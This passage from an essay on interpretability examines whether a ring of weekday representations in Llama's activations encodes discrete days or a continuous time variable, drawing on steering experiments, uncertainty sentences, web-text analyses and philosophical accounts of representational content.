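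When Gupta and colleagues removed the seven weekday names from the possible next tokens, the seven steps became smaller but did not disappear. The steps also appeared with random sets of other tokens. This suggests that they do not merely reflect the presence of the weekday names in the output.

### Clock times

The finding about "very early" and "very late" needed a different reply. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours and all seven days. They confirmed that earlier times moved the activation towards the previous day and later times towards the next.

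But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously, a time near midnight should have been about halfway between two days, or 22 to 30 degrees from the nearest one. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

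A steering experiment tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the average predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then made changes of the same size in the direction that separates "late" from "early", leaving out any movement along the ring. This moved the average 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A random direction had almost no effect.

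This is the most convincing part of the reply, because the successful intervention shows that the model can respond to a change of this size. It also fits Funkhouser's model well. Time in the week would have two axes, a discrete one for the day and another for the hour, as colour has separate axes for hue and brightness. "Late on Monday" would then combine Monday on the day axis with a late position on the hour axis. A drawback for the network is that 11 p.m. on Monday and 1 a.m. on Tuesday would be a full day apart on the day axis, although they are only two hours apart.

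### Divided expectations

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the gaps between weekdays represent uncertainty by writing sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They used every pair of days and varied the adverbs in five grades, from "always" for the first day and "never" for the second to the reverse. They read the activation at the full stop in layer 28.

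As the sentence became more evenly balanced between the two days, the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, rather than round the ring towards the other day. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while its angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke. An average over all the sentences could still have fallen between the two spokes, because it combined activations from both.

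"Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" could describe a varying timetable rather than uncertainty about a particular flight, but the same pattern appeared with "perhaps", stated odds and percentages. Neighbouring days are a more serious weakness, because their spokes are too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly. The evidence against intermediate points is therefore clearer for pairs such as Monday and Wednesday than for Monday and Tuesday.

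The inward movement suggests that activations near the centre might have less specific content. If distance from the centre reflects how strongly a sentence indicates a particular day, these activations could represent some day or other, just as the hen can be represented without a particular number of spots. But an activation on the inner part of Monday's spoke would not show whether the alternative was Wednesday or Thursday, so if the model keeps that information, it must store it outside this plane.

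### Ordinary text

Some other concept might fill the gaps between weekdays, so Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday name. Some of the activations fell between the averages for two days. To remove the shifts shared by all seven days, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The activations then formed seven separate clusters, and their typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, because the text before the day had shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

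So the gaps are empty only after a correction that uses six sentences the model never reads. In a single run, the model has to distinguish a Monday shifted by context from an ordinary Tuesday. It could do this by taking account of the context, or by getting the day from dimensions outside the ring's plane. Either way, an activation that lands in the gap because its whole ring has moved is not evidence that the model represents a value between two days.

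### How far the reply goes

Gupta and colleagues do not regard the circular arrangement as spurious, and they acknowledge limits to their conclusion. The fitting method determines the curve's path between the weekdays, so another curve through the same seven averages might cross less sensitive regions. They defend their choice of curve on the grounds that the earlier study used it. The weekday names in the output account for a substantial part of the sensitivity pattern. They also do not know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that a model normally produces.

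The sensitivity results are therefore suggestive on their own, and stronger when combined with the other experiments, which looked for sentences that might fill the gaps and did not depend on plateaus. Those experiments mainly concern Llama, however, and test only the most plausible intermediate values. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a concept with seven values is especially likely to have a discrete representation.

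### Circular order without continuous content

Seven separate states can still have structural content. The isomorphism between the ring and the week involves only the seven points and the seven days. If some process in the network uses the closeness of Monday's point to Tuesday's, that closeness can represent that the days are consecutive, even if no state lies between the two points. Johnson's discrete cyclic order is enough for this, and so are the one-degree steps of Kulvicki's thermometer.

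The evidence counts against the further claim that the ring represents a continuous variable. On Shea's account, a correspondence has to explain past success, and points that no sentence produces have not contributed to any success. These points might still have content by extension, like a height the mercury in a thermometer has never reached, if later layers applied one rule all the way around the ring. The step-like response is evidence that later layers do not do this.

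This also limits what one can infer from distances. A theory that gives content to distances should use the 21 straight-line distances between the averages for pairs of days, because the length of the fitted curve between two days depends on a path that the researchers drew. Similarly, steering a model halfway from Monday to Tuesday puts it in a state for which nothing determines a correct value, so if the output is strange, the model has not misrepresented a time near midnight.

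The proposal about determinables still holds in a modified form. The determinable is day of the week, its property space has seven points, and the seven spokes, not the whole curve, represent its determinates.

The answer could easily be different for a concept that has intermediate values. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position varies continuously, and the network's activations for different positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve in 20 steps, the predicted frames showed the car climbing through the positions in between. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the frames showed a blurred car that then jumped to its final position. These frames are good evidence that intermediate points represent intermediate positions. The reported correlation of 0.99 between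 activations and outputs is weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated the output probabilities from distances between activations.

A curve for years could also have gaps between consecutive years such as 1987 and 1988, because no whole year lies between them. But nine years lie between 1980 and 1990, so researchers could fit the curve without those nine and check whether their activations fall where it predicts. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix passed a similar test on numbers left out of the fit.

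Colour would be a better test of continuity, but Gupta and colleagues leave it for future work. Orange lies between red and yellow, and further shades, many without common names, lie between red and orange. Researchers could specify these shades with numerical colour codes, check whether the activations fill the spaces between the named colours, and then repeat the steering at an early layer. The loop would represent a set of colour categories if the output changed in steps centred on "red", "orange" and "yellow", or hue itself if the output changed evenly and the model described the intermediate points as intermediate shades.
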